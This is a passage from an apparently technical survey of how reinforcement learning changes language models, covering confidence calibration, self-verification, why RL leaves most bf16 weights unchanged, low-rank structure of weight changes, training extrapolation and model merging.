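| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 11.3% | 0.760 | 87% | 0.670 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 46.7% | 0.342 | 81% | 0.847 |
| DeepCoder-14B (RL added) | 57.7% | 0.222 | 80% | 0.873 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 9.7% | 0.752 | 85% | 0.695 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 65.7% | 0.240 | 90% | 0.813 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B-Preview (RL added) | 51.3% | 0.183 | 70% | 0.928 |

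In the 14-billion-parameter models, most of the improvement in the gap probably came from higher accuracy. The AUC is a better indicator of self-checking because it measures whether the model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. It rose at every stage, so the models did get better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

The improvement didn't extend to factual questions. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, distillation increased the gap from 0.625 to 0.719 in the 14-billion-parameter model. Across two factual tests, the instruction-trained model declined to answer 1,136 questions, compared with 102 for the distilled model and 103 for the RL model.

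RL can also make calibration worse. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), GRPO raised Qwen3-8B's average confidence on AIME problems from about 0.88 to above 0.98, including on answers it got wrong. The experiment used the model's non-thinking mode, whereas Zeng and colleagues studied models that already wrote long chains of thought.

A model's stated confidence also leaves out some of the information that a probe can find. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) measured calibration on trivia questions. For Qwen3-14B, the average error was 0.178 for stated confidence and 0.015 for a probe. The probe had an advantage because the researchers had fitted it to 10,000 questions from the same source.

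### Whether training for answers improves checking

Some ability to correct errors appears during pretraining. In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), Essential AI planted mistakes in chains of thought and tested whether successive snapshots of OLMo-2, an open model, could still reach the right answer. Later snapshots did so more often, though none had been trained with RL.

Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, examined 13 snapshots of a small OLMo-2 model taken during RL. They changed a number in an early step of a correct solution and fitted probes to detect the error at a later step that depended on it. The probes' AUC stayed between 0.798 and 0.840, with no clear trend. This is consistent with RL reusing an ability the model already had, but accuracy on grade-school problems rose only from 58.0% to 61.3%, so there was little improvement to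 explain. The first snapshot came after 200 steps of RL, so any earlier change would not appear in the results.

In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) used RL to train some copies of a model to solve problems and others only to judge whether their own solutions were right. The table shows how often each copy correctly judged solutions written by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

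| Starting model | Before RL | RL on solving | RL on judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Rewarding correct answers did not reliably improve judgement, although in the largest model it helped almost as much as training on judgement itself. The models trained only to judge solved problems about as well as those trained to solve them. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) found that as models got better at solving problems during RL, they also got better at judging a final answer on its own, but tended to get worse at judging the full reasoning.

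Distillation can also teach a model to write out checks of its answers without making it much better at correcting them. Kang and colleagues took two instruction-tuned models and trained them on solutions that ended after either the first or the sixth statement of the answer, keeping the total number of tokens the same. The longer solutions raised accuracy by about 4 points more than the shorter ones. Almost all of that difference came from better first answers, and only 0.3 points from later corrections.

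### What would show that RL created the check

In the CountDown model, RL seems to have taught the model to use a comparison it could already make. To show that RL had created a new check, researchers would need a base model that could not tell right attempts from wrong ones even with worked examples. They would then have to find heads or MLP components that the check depends on after RL but not before. Restoring the base model's weights in those components should remove the check, while restoring them in the same number of random components should not. Comparing the RL model with a distilled model built from the same base would show whether imitation produces the same components. All the models should judge the same written attempts, including wrong ones, so that differences in their writing can't explain the result.

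CountDown is a poor task for finding new mechanisms because pretraining already teaches models to match a number to an earlier copy. A better task would require the model to judge a step with nothing in the prompt to match it against. A much simpler and useful first test for the correctness probes would be to run base Llama on the distilled model's text, as Ward, Lin and colleagues did for backtracking, and see whether a probe on base Llama's activations predicts which answers are right as well as a probe on the distilled model's does.

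## Whether reinforcement learning changes only a few weights

Training changes a network by changing its weights. Researchers can count the changed weights by subtracting the old values from the new ones, without probes, feature dictionaries or labelled text. If RL altered only a small part of the network, that would seem to support the view that it reuses what the base model already had. The count is low for RL, but researchers disagree about why, and until they know the reason, the count is weak evidence about reuse.

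### The original claim

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after training. Their measure, update sparsity, is the share of weights that stay the same:

$$\text{sparsity} = 1 - \frac{\|\theta^1-\theta^0\|_0}{n}$$

Here $\theta^0$ and $\theta^1$ are the weights before and after training, $\|\cdot\|_0$ counts the nonzero entries, and $n$ is the number of weights. If training changes 200 weights out of 1,000, the sparsity is 80%. Two weights counted as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001.

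RL left between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights unchanged, while SFT left only 6% to 15% unchanged. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86.0% of the base model's weights were unchanged after thousands of steps of RL. The 14% that changed is about 94 billion weights, so a sparse update can still be far larger than the rank-1 adapters, which have 8 million parameters.

Nearly every weight matrix across the layers changed to a similar degree, and the changes within each matrix had nearly full rank. The exceptions were the layer normalization weights, which rescale activations and hardly changed.

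Four of the seven algorithms in the comparison aren't RL in the sense used here. Direct preference optimization (DPO), for example, trains a model to prefer one existing answer over another, without a checker or new answers from the model. The other three, GRPO, PPO and PRIME (which also rewards intermediate steps), train a model on its own answers. They left 68.5% to 86.0% of the models' weights unchanged.

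The tolerance also matters more for some models than for others. When Mukherjee and colleagues tightened it to 0.00000001, the share of unchanged weights fell from 80.8% to 52.5% in one PPO model, but only from 68.5% to 68.1% in DeepSeek's GRPO mathematics model. Across the 12 models they tested this way, the share at the strictest tolerance ranged from 50% to 88%, still far more than SFT's 6% to 15%.

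### Training only the weights that changed

Mukherjee and colleagues next tested whether training needed the other weights. They trained a model in full and recorded which weights had changed by the end. Then they repeated the training from the same starting model, with the same data and settings, but set the gradient to zero for every weight that had not changed the first time. They did this once with DPO and once with PRIME.

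The models trained with most of the network frozen did at least as well as the fully trained ones. The PRIME model scored 72.2% on MATH500, compared with 69.8% after full training, and the DPO model averaged 41.9% across five tests, compared with 40.3%. These gains could be chance, but freezing most of the network did not seriously lower the scores.

They also argue that restricted training arrives at nearly the same model, because 94.0% of the weights matched in the DPO experiment and 90.5% in the PRIME one. Most of this agreement is automatic, since a weight outside the recorded set has its original value in both models. Full training left it unchanged, and restricted training froze it. If the DPO run left about 81% of the weights unchanged, as in the released DPO model, then about a third of the remaining weights differed between the two versions. For PRIME, with about 77% unchanged, roughly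 40% of the remaining weights differed. All the weights matched to within 0.0001, but the paper doesn't report how many weights of the untrained model would also have passed this looser test.

It may not matter much which weights RL is allowed to change. Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026), in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, chose 1% of a model's weights at random, froze the rest and ran RL. They repeated this with 20 random sets in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, and nearly all the runs matched or beat training all the weights. Any two sets shared only about 0.5% of their combined weights, as expected by chance. Performance dropped sharply when they trained 0.01% of the weights or fewer. It was also worse when they trained only the first or the last layer.

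So training only a particular subnetwork can be enough even if a random set of weights would work as well. But the results with random sets don't show that ordinary RL could succeed with so few changes, because Adewuyi and colleagues used a learning rate 100 times as high for the 1% runs as for full training, which let each trained weight move much further. The restricted runs also collapsed more often.

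### Counting changes in a 16-bit format

Most language models store their weights in bfloat16 (bf16), a 16-bit format with two to three significant decimal digits. The gap between neighbouring values grows with their size. Near 0.02, bf16 can store 0.01990 and 0.02002 but nothing in between, while near 0.000001 the gaps are more than ten thousand times smaller. A fixed tolerance is therefore an unreliable test of whether a weight has changed. If a weight doubled from 0.000001 to 0.000002, it would count as unchanged under the 0.00001 rule, although bf16 has more than a hundred values between the two.

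Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, replaced the fixed tolerance with a relative one. They count a weight $w$ as unchanged if its new value $\hat{w}$ satisfies

$$|\hat{w}-w| \le 0.001\,\max(|w|,|\hat{w}|)$$

Neighbouring bf16 values always differ by more than 0.39%, so a weight counts as unchanged only if its stored value is exactly the same. The table gives some of the results.

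| Before | After | Training | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | SFT | 2.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepScaleR-1.5B | RL | 53.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | NV-ProRL | RL, long run | 38.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | SFT | 0.6% |
| Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | Klear-Reasoner-8B | RL | 69.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | GT-Qwen3-8B-Base | RL | 79.9% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | Huan and colleagues' SFT model | SFT | 18.8% |
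| Qwen3-14B-Base | Huan and colleagues' RL model | RL | 68.3% |

Across all the models, RL left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged, while SFT left 0.6% to 18.8% unchanged. The first two rows give the clearest comparison because they follow one network through distillation and then RL. Distillation changed nearly every weight in the base model. RL then changed fewer than half of the weights in the distilled model and raised its AIME score by about 14 points.

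In the Qwen3-8B rows, RL applied directly to the base model left even more weights unchanged than RL after SFT. This is evidence against the idea that RL changes few weights because SFT has already taught the model to reason.

Longer training changes more weights. The long NV-ProRL run changed over 60% of them, and *Sparsity Curse* (2026) also finds that sparsity, the share of weights left unchanged, falls as RL continues. In the PRIME run that Mukherjee and colleagues followed, sparsity seemed to level off at around 80%. The size of the "small subnetwork" therefore depends partly on when training stops.

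The number of changed weights is also a poor guide to whether training built anything new. Minder and colleagues' BatchTopK crosscoder detected no new features in R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B after Nvidia's long run of further RL. If that run changed as many weights as NV-ProRL did, most of the model's weights changed without producing a feature the crosscoder could detect. Conversely, changing a few weights could create a new circuit by connecting existing parts.

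### The three-gate theory

Zhu and colleagues explain the pattern with three "gates" that an update passes through. The first limits its size. Because RL uses the model's own recent answers and clips each update, each step alters the model's output only slightly. They show that this also limits the change to the weights, $\Delta$:

$$\|\Delta\|_2 \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{2K}{\mu}}$$

Here $K$ is the largest allowed change in the output probabilities, measured as a KL divergence, and $\mu$ is how sensitive the output is to the weights in the least sensitive direction of the update. If the output barely responds to weight changes in some direction, $\mu$ is tiny and the weights can change a lot, so the limit may be loose in practice.

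The second gate is the structure that pretraining has given the weight matrices. Each matrix amplifies some input directions far more than others, and changing how it treats those directions would alter the output sharply. The theory predicts that small updates will mostly affect other directions. The third gate is rounding, which hides any change too small for bf16 to record. On this account, RL pushes on most of the weights, but the updates look sparse because only the larger changes show up in the stored file.

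The main evidence for the second gate is that separate RL runs change many of the same weights. Zhu and colleagues compared five models that different teams had trained from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with different data and algorithms. For each pair, they divided the number of weights that changed in both models by the number that changed in either. In one layer's query matrix, which helps determine what each attention head looks for, this ratio averaged 0.58, compared with 0.43 by chance. If each run changed about 60% of the weights, then about 73% of the weights changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 60% by chance. Mukherjee and colleagues found an overlap further above chance between two DPO runs with different random seeds, at about 60% compared with an expected 37%.

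Rounding could produce this overlap without the second gate. A small weight needs only a small change to reach the next bf16 value, and all five runs started with the same small weights. Zhu and colleagues found that small weights changed more often than chance predicts. They also found that RL tends to avoid "principal" weights, those with the largest values in a low-rank approximation of each matrix. But these weights are often large in the original matrix too, which makes them harder to change in bf16.

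They tested the second gate more directly by scrambling two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base. They rotated some of the matrices, and in one layer also reordered the attention heads, without changing the model's output. After RL, the overlap with an ordinary run fell to chance in the scrambled layers and stayed high elsewhere. This shows that which positions change depends on how the pretrained weights are arranged, but not whether the cause is the weights' structure or rounding. Rotating a matrix mixes its entries and so moves the small weights, which means the overlap would also disappear if rounding were the cause.

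### Why almost every gradient is non-zero but few weights change

Mukherjee and colleagues thought updates were sparse largely because most weights received no gradient, which would be the simplest explanation. In their PRIME run, about 72% of the weights appeared never to have been updated, and another 8% had moved and then returned to their original values.

*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) reports that about 99% of gradients were non-zero at every step of GRPO, yet about 99% of the bf16 weights stayed the same from one step to the next. The result held for five Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights.

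The explanation starts with Adam, the usual method for turning gradients into weight changes:

$$\Delta w = \eta\,\frac{\hat{m}}{\sqrt{\hat{v}}+\epsilon}$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\hat{m}$ is a running average of the weight's recent gradients, $\hat{v}$ is a running average of their squares, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. The fraction is about 1 whether the gradient stays at 0.5 or at 0.0005. A typical step is therefore about as large as the learning rate, regardless of the gradient's size.

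To show up in bf16, a step has to carry the weight past the midpoint between two stored values. Miahi and Belilovsky put the necessary change at about $|w|/256$, which can be up to twice the exact figure. For a weight of 0.02, that is

$$\frac{0.02}{256} \approx 0.00008$$

At the learning rate used in their experiments, 0.000003, one step is about 26 times too small. Only weights smaller than about 0.0008 in magnitude are likely to change in a single step, and about 95% to 98% of the weights in the five models are larger than that.

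The small steps still add up during training because the training program keeps a second copy of the weights in a 32-bit format and applies the steps to it. The program rounds this copy to bf16 for the model's computations. After about 26 steps in the same direction, the bf16 value of our example weight would change.

In *SparseRL-Sync*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) directly compared number formats. During a GRPO run on a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights, they measured how many weights changed between successive updates of the copy of the model that generates the answers.

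| Format | Weights that changed |
|---|---|
| 32-bit | 99.46% |
| 16-bit, with finer steps than bf16 (FP16) | 2.43% |
| bf16 | 0.61% |
| 8-bit (FP8) | 0.07% |

The training was the same in every row, so the format alone accounts for the difference. Four other RL settings gave almost the same bf16 figure, and each update left at least 98% of bf16 weights unchanged in models with 8 to 671 billion weights. Miahi and Belilovsky also cite Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, who found that training entirely in 32-bit format eliminates sparsity.

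These figures are for single updates, so they don't directly measure how many weights differ at the end of a run. If each update changed a new random 0.6% of weights, about 90% would have changed at least once after 400 updates. But the same positions often change again. Hu, Zhao and colleagues found that by the tenth update, more than 70% of the changed positions had changed before, whereas random selection would give about 5%. Small weights would change repeatedly because they need so little movement to do so. A weight that has just crossed a midpoint is also still close to it and can easily cross back.

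### What rounding costs

*bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (Gao and Gao, 2026) tested whether rounding hides only meaningless changes, in which case removing it would make no difference to what the model learned. RL updates the 32-bit copy of the weights but generates answers with the bf16 copy. With Qwen3-1.7B at a learning rate of 0.000001, only 0.4% to 0.5% of the bf16 weights changed per step, so the bf16 copy lagged 50 to 150 steps behind the 32-bit copy.

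In one test, the model was trained for a single step and then given 64 logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars. With 32-bit weights, accuracy rose from 17% to 84%. With the copy rounded to bf16, it was still 19% after three steps. Such a large jump after one step probably reflects something simple, such as the form of the answer, more than new reasoning. But it shows that changes too small to register in bf16 can together have a large effect.

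Their remedy is stochastic rounding. If a 32-bit weight lies a quarter of the way from one bf16 value to the next, the program rounds it up a quarter of the time and down the rest of the time. In general, for a weight $\theta$ between a lower value $\lfloor\theta\rfloor$ and the next value a distance $u$ above it, the chance of rounding up is

$$p = \frac{\theta-\lfloor\theta\rfloor}{u}$$

The average stored value then equals the true value, so small changes take effect gradually instead of only after they add up to cross the rounding midpoint. The program also has to compute gradients on the same rounded copy of the model that generated the answers, because training collapsed in several runs when it didn't.

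Over 25 matched pairs of runs, the new method scored an average of 6.1 percentage points higher than ordinary rounding. It was ahead by more than a point in 18 pairs and behind by more than a point in one. About half or more of the total gain came from zebra puzzles, where the solver works out who lives in which house. On these puzzles, ordinary rounding ended at 33% and the new method at 57%. The gains on mathematics were mostly 3 to 5 points, though the new method was 0.8 points behind in one MATH comparison.

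The exception was a task about inferring functions on lists, where the new method scored 52.3%, compared with 66.8% for ordinary rounding. Without the lag, the model quickly stopped writing out its reasoning and gave only answers. Adding a deliberate delay raised the score to about 71%. The size of the average gain is uncertain because the models had at most 4 billion weights and many comparisons used a single run. Zhu and colleagues report that Shenfeld and colleagues saw no improvement in performance from 32-bit storage.

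Gao and Gao also found that the two copies can become very different models. At one point in a run on programming problems, the bf16 copy solved 59.8% of a test set and the 32-bit copy 9.1%. In this case, the weights that look unchanged in bf16 had evidently changed enough to make the model worse.

Someone studying a released bf16 model can treat a weight as unchanged if its stored value is the same before and after RL, because the model runs on the stored numbers. But that doesn't show that RL had no tendency to change the weight. With stochastic rounding, 2% to 15% of the bf16 weights changed per step and the models usually learned at least as well as without it, so RL doesn't need the stored changes to be as sparse as they usually are.

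### Learning rate, training text or RL itself

Rounding affects SFT too, so it can't explain by itself why SFT changes so many more weights. The obvious additional factor is the learning rate. Miahi and Belilovsky found that GRPO became unstable above about 0.000005, so RL usually runs at rates where most steps are too small to change the rounded weights. SFT is stable at much higher rates. Huan and colleagues trained their SFT model at fifty times the learning rate of their RL model, which could account for much of the difference in unchanged weights (18.8% for SFT and 68.3% for RL). When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate in RL, most of the sparsity disappeared.

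Mukherjee and colleagues propose a different cause, the source of the training text. A model already assigns high probability to its own answers, so learning from them should require little change. When they used SFT to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own correct answers, 91.2% of the weights stayed the same. DPO on text unlike the model's own left only about 7% unchanged. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO lowered the share of unchanged weights only slightly, from 69.8% to 68.8%. But some of these comparisons use models released by other teams, so the learning rate could have varied along with the text.

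Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, varied the learning rate and the source of the training text separately. They trained small Llama and Qwen models to match a larger teacher's next-token probabilities, using text written by either the teacher or the student. In the main Llama experiments, 85% to 90% of the weights stayed the same at a learning rate of 0.00001, and 52% to 60% at 0.00005. Training on the student's own text never changed fewer weights than training on the teacher's text under the same conditions. With one of the two loss functions, the lower learning rate gave about the same accuracy as the higher one, so the larger changes to the weights weren't necessary for learning the task.

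This is good evidence that imitation can produce sparse updates, and that the learning rate matters more than the source of the text. But the training lasted only 150 steps, and the experiment didn't include RL. Each teacher also belonged to the same model family as its student, so its text may have resembled the student's own output more than R1's reasoning resembled Qwen's. Gao and Gao cite a similar result from a study of on-policy distillation, in which 97% of the 32-bit weights changed but only 7% to 11% of their bf16 copies did.

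RL may still have an effect of its own. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) used the same learning rate, amount of data and number of passes for both methods, and SFT still changed the weights much more than RL did. Discarding part of the SFT update lowered accuracy by at most about a point, while discarding part of the RL update lowered it noticeably more. The study measured the size of the changes, not how many bf16 weights stayed the same, but larger changes should be rounded away less often.

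A rough calculation suggests how RL could produce smaller changes at the same learning rate. Over 400 steps at 0.000003, a weight that always moves in the same direction travels 0.0012, about 15 times the distance that our weight of 0.02 needs. Rounding can't hide that. If the direction is random at each step, the typical distance is only

$$\sqrt{400}\times 0.000003 = 0.00006$$

which is just below the threshold. So if most weights look unchanged after a whole run, their updates must largely have cancelled out. RL's updates may cancel more often because its one reward per answer is a noisier signal than SFT's target for every token. None of these studies measured how consistently each weight moves under the two methods, so this explanation remains a guess.

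### An experiment that would separate the causes

With the usual settings, RL leaves many more stored bf16 weights unchanged than SFT does, and this holds across model families, RL algorithms and ways of counting. Most of the 32-bit weights do change, however. Researchers have not yet settled how much of the difference between RL and SFT comes from the learning rate, the training text or the reward signal.

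To separate these, researchers would need to train copies of one base model on the same problems with RL, with SFT on the model's own correct answers, and with SFT on a teacher's answers. They should run each method at several learning rates between about 0.000001 and 0.000005, where RL is stable, using the same optimizer, number of steps and number of tokens. They should also save both the 32-bit and bf16 weights, and compare the models after equal numbers of steps and at equal accuracy. Without the comparison at equal accuracy, a method whose model had learned less would appear to change fewer weights.

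If the learning rate is the main cause, all three methods should leave similar shares of weights unchanged at any given rate. If the source of the text matters most, SFT on the model's own answers should resemble RL, and SFT on the teacher's answers should change many more weights. If the reward signal matters, RL should change fewer weights than either kind of SFT, and its updates should cancel out more often in the saved 32-bit weights.

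## What shape the weight changes take, and which tokens they affect

Counting the changed weights doesn't show which changes correct the model's answers and which have no effect. To find out which parts of the weight change matter, some researchers have split it into components, added some of them to the base model, and tested how well the resulting model reasons. Others have compared the base and trained models' predictions token by token.

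### Splitting a weight change into components

The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes the change in a weight matrix, $\Delta W$, as a sum of rank-1 matrices:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\,\mathbf{u}_i\mathbf{v}_i^{T}$$

Each component works like a rank-1 adapter, reading the input along $\mathbf{v}_i$ and writing to the output along $\mathbf{u}_i$. Its strength is $\sigma_i$, and the components run from strongest to weakest. For example,

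$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix} = 3\cdot\frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix} + 1\cdot\frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The first component has strength 3 and responds to the sum of the two inputs, while the second has strength 1 and responds to their difference. For the input (1, 1), the first component produces the whole output, (3, 3). For (1, −1), the second produces the whole output, (1, −1).

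Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, kept only the strongest component of each matrix's change and scaled it up to the size of the whole change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In the example, the whole change has size $\sqrt{3^2+1^2}$, or 3.16, so they would multiply the first component by about 1.05. They then added the scaled components to the base model. For models trained with RL, the result reached, on average, 99.17% of the fully trained model's accuracy.

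The ratio overstates how much of the gain is recovered, because even a barely trained model gets a high ratio. Qwen3-8B-Base scored 62.25% on MATH500 after 5% of an RL run and 80.95% at the end, a ratio of 77%. The result for RL still holds, because a ratio of 99.17% would mean recovering about 96% of the gain made after that early point.

The table compares training methods on MATH500. DAPO is a version of GRPO with a looser upper clipping limit and no penalty for drift.

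| Training | Average size of change | Strongest component's share of the size | Accuracy ratio, strongest component only | Accuracy ratio, strongest 90% of components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL (DAPO) | 0.01 | 19.3% | 100% | 100% |
| DPO | 0.79 | 11.4% | 62.3% | 93.3% |
| On-policy distillation | 1.46 | 10.5% | 56.4% | 89.3% |
| SFT | 10.75 | 7.7% | 2.5% | 46.8% |
| Distillation | 21.24 | 12.6% | 1.5% | 23.3% |

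Cai and colleagues conclude that dependence on one component is distinctive of RL. The low figures for SFT and distillation are weak evidence for this, because the rebuilt models did far worse than models with no extra training. The distilled model started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scores 71.5% on MATH problems according to *Sparsity Curse*. A ratio of 1.5% means that the rebuilt model solved almost nothing, so the procedure had broken it. Scaling up may be the cause, since it made one component of an already large change about eight times as strong. The ratios also fall steadily as the size of the change grows, so size could explain the pattern just as well as the training method does.

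The rank-1 adapters trained on R1's reasoning recovered most of the gain from full SFT, which also weakens the case for a sharp contrast between RL and distillation. Imitation can work through very simple weight changes if training is restricted to them from the start, though unrestricted SFT apparently doesn't produce such changes.

### Extending a training run without training

If the strongest component changes steadily during RL, a few early checkpoints should be enough to predict the final model. Cai and colleagues tested this by fitting a straight line relating each matrix's strongest component to the checkpoint's accuracy, then solving for the component that should match full accuracy. With checkpoints from the first 40% of a DAPO run on Qwen3-8B-Base, the predicted model averaged 53.3% on six benchmarks. The real model had reached 46.3% at that point and finished at 53.4%. With GRPO,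 the predicted model scored about two points below the finished one. The fit uses MATH500 scores, so the result on that benchmark isn't an independent test.

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, extrapolate without accuracy scores. They write each matrix's change at every training step as one long list of numbers, and use an SVD to find the single list $\mathbf{v}$ that best fits them all:

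$$\Delta W_t \approx c_t\,\mathbf{v}$$

The number $c_t$ grows almost linearly, so they extrapolate it to a later step. They also call this "rank-1", but in a different sense. If the change at step 200 is exactly twice the change at step 100, training has moved along one line, even if the change itself has thousands of components.

| Model | MATH score before RL | After 500 steps of RL | Extrapolated from the first 75 or 100 steps |
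|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48.2% | 71.5% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 64.0% | 85.5% | 85.6% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 73.9% | 88.5% | 87.4% |

Most of the gain comes early, so extrapolation is easier than it looks. The smallest model already scored 67.8% when extrapolated only to step 100. Extrapolating too far also fails. With 50 observed steps, the 8-billion-weight model scored 84.7% when extrapolated to step 500 but 22.7% at step 1,000. Wei and colleagues cite a competing method by Chen, Qian and colleagues, who argue that the path need not be straight and train a network to predict it.

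Within those limits, the results suggest that during an RL run the weights drift steadily in a way that improves the model, but also move a lot in ways that contribute little. Adding more directions to the extrapolation made it slightly worse. This fits the guess that many of RL's weight updates cancel out over a run.

### How a full-rank change can depend on one component

Mukherjee and colleagues found that RL's weight changes have nearly full rank, which seems to contradict the dominance of one component. But rank counts every component that isn't zero, however weak. Suppose a change has 4,096 components, one of strength 1 and the rest of strength 0.08. It has full rank, and although the strongest component is over 12 times as strong as any other, it accounts for only a small share of the size:

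$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 4095\times 0.08^2}} \approx 0.19$$

That is close to the 19.3% measured for RL. Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, found the same pattern across RL models, with one strong component and a long tail of weak ones. Together, the weak components make up almost all of the squared size.

Rounding can create part of that tail. A change that adds 1 to all four entries of a 2 by 2 matrix has rank 1. If bf16 storage loses one of the four additions, the stored change has rank 2. In a large matrix where rounding hides most of the changes, the same effect could produce thousands of weak components.

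Which components matter depends on the input. In the 4,096-component example, if an input of length 1 has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the strongest component's input direction, that component adds 0.5 to the output and all the others together add about 0.07. If the input points in a random direction, the strongest component adds only about 0.016 and the others together add about 0.08. A single component can therefore control the output if most reasoning text produces activations along its input direction.

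The strongest component still can't account for the whole gain at its natural strength. Cai and colleagues multiplied it by about five for the RL model in the table. When they varied the scaling, accuracy peaked at about 0.7 of that full scaling, which is still more than three times the natural strength if the same fraction applies here. Several other strong components also improved reasoning considerably when tested one at a time. Most likely, several components affect the model in a similar way, and enlarging one compensates for removing the others.

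Ye and colleagues tested what the weaker components do by removing them during training. They ran GRPO on Countdown puzzles and, every ten steps, replaced the accumulated weight change with its strongest component. Training reward was much lower than in ordinary GRPO, but test accuracy was only slightly lower. They conclude that the weaker components mostly help the model fit its training problems.

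They also argue that these components preserve abilities outside mathematics, because keeping only the strongest one lowers scores on other tests. For an RL-trained Qwen2.5-7B model, the score fell from 74.3% to 71.2% on general knowledge questions and from 77.4% to 73.2% on safety questions. But Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, apparently the model it started from, scored 74.6% and 78.3% with none of the components. It had those abilities before RL, so they can't be stored in the weaker components. Enlarging the strongest component may have lowered the scores.

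### The same positions, changed in different directions

Separate RL runs tend to change many of the same weights, but this doesn't necessarily mean that they learn the same thing. Two changes can affect the same weights in unrelated directions. For example, the changes (1, 1) and (1, −1) to a pair of weights each alter both weights, but their cosine similarity is zero.

*When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (McClendon, 2026) compared two copies of Qwen3-8B, one trained on easier tasks and the other on harder tasks in a simulated set of phone and computer apps. About 65% of the changed positions overlapped, but the two models moved a shared weight in the same direction only 51.9% of the time, close to chance. The cosine similarity between their weight changes was 0.06 to 0.10, compared with about 0.80 for two checkpoints of the same run. The positions overlap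 partly because both runs trained LoRA adapters on the same matrices. In ordinary RL, rounding could also increase the overlap, because it favours changes to small weights, whatever the direction of the change.

*Sparsity Curse* reports that pairs of mathematics models trained by different teams have nearly perpendicular weight changes in every layer, and describes these changes as separate shortcuts to the same skill. That description may be too strong, because nearly perpendicular changes can still share their strongest component. If two runs learned exactly the same strongest component, making up 19.3% of the size of each change, and were otherwise unrelated, their overall cosine similarity would be only $0.193^2$, or about 0.04. Comparing the strongest components directly would be a better test.

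The separation seems to be real across different tasks. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, trained R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B separately on mathematics, science, logic and code. The weight changes from different tasks had cosine similarities of around 0.00001 after RL, too low for even a modest shared component, and 0.1 or more after SFT. They attribute this partly to GRPO's advantages, which add up to zero for each question. Suppose making a right answer more likely would push some weight by 6, and making a wrong one more likely would push it by 4. With advantages of +1 and −1, the net push is 6 − 4 = 2, and the 4 they share cancels out. SFT has no wrong answers to subtract, so anything common to all the teacher's texts, such as their style, would push the weights in the same direction on every task.

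### What happens when researchers merge RL models

Merging combines the weight changes of two models that started from the same base. If the changes don't interfere, the merged model should keep both sets of skills. *Sparsity Curse* found that RL models lose skills when merged. Two 7-billion-weight RL models scored 72.5% and 80.1% on MATH, but averaging their weights gave 63.0%, below the base model's 71.5%. Averaging two SFT models that scored 71.5% and 45.5% gave 71.9%. This is not clear evidence that SFT models merge better, because the second model was much worse than the base and averaging may only have undone that damage.

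Direct conflict between the changes doesn't explain the losses. When the same researchers merged a mathematics model with a coding model, 18.45% of weights had changed in both, but only 1.92% had moved in opposite directions. The merged model still scored only 15.2% on a coding test, compared with 36.6% for the coding model. *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026) argues that standard merging suits sparse RL changes poorly. One reason is that averaging two models halves any change found in only one of them.

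Merging has worked much better in controlled experiments. In *Enough is as good as a feast*, Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B on five tasks with either SFT or GRPO and merged them in pairs. They used TIES, among other methods, which drops small weight changes and keeps the larger change when two models move a weight in opposite directions. With TIES, the RL models lost 7.1% of their average score and the SFT models lost 19%. In McClendon's experiment, merged models completed 14.3% and 15.5% of the 168 test tasks, compared with 16.1% for a model trained on both sets together. Those differences could easily be chance with so few tasks.

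The released models in *Sparsity Curse* came from teams that used different data and algorithms, and possibly different prompts, which may be why they merged so badly. The controlled studies give better evidence about RL itself, and suggest that its changes interfere less than SFT's. Ren and colleagues found that random weight changes of the same size hardly affected SFT or RL models, but moving an SFT model's weights towards those of a model trained on another task made it worse. On mathematics, the size of the weight change was 6.5 after SFT on other text, 2.36 after SFT on the model's own correct answers and 0.78 after RL. Training on the model's own text therefore seems to account for much of the reduction, but not all of it.

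### How few token predictions RL changes

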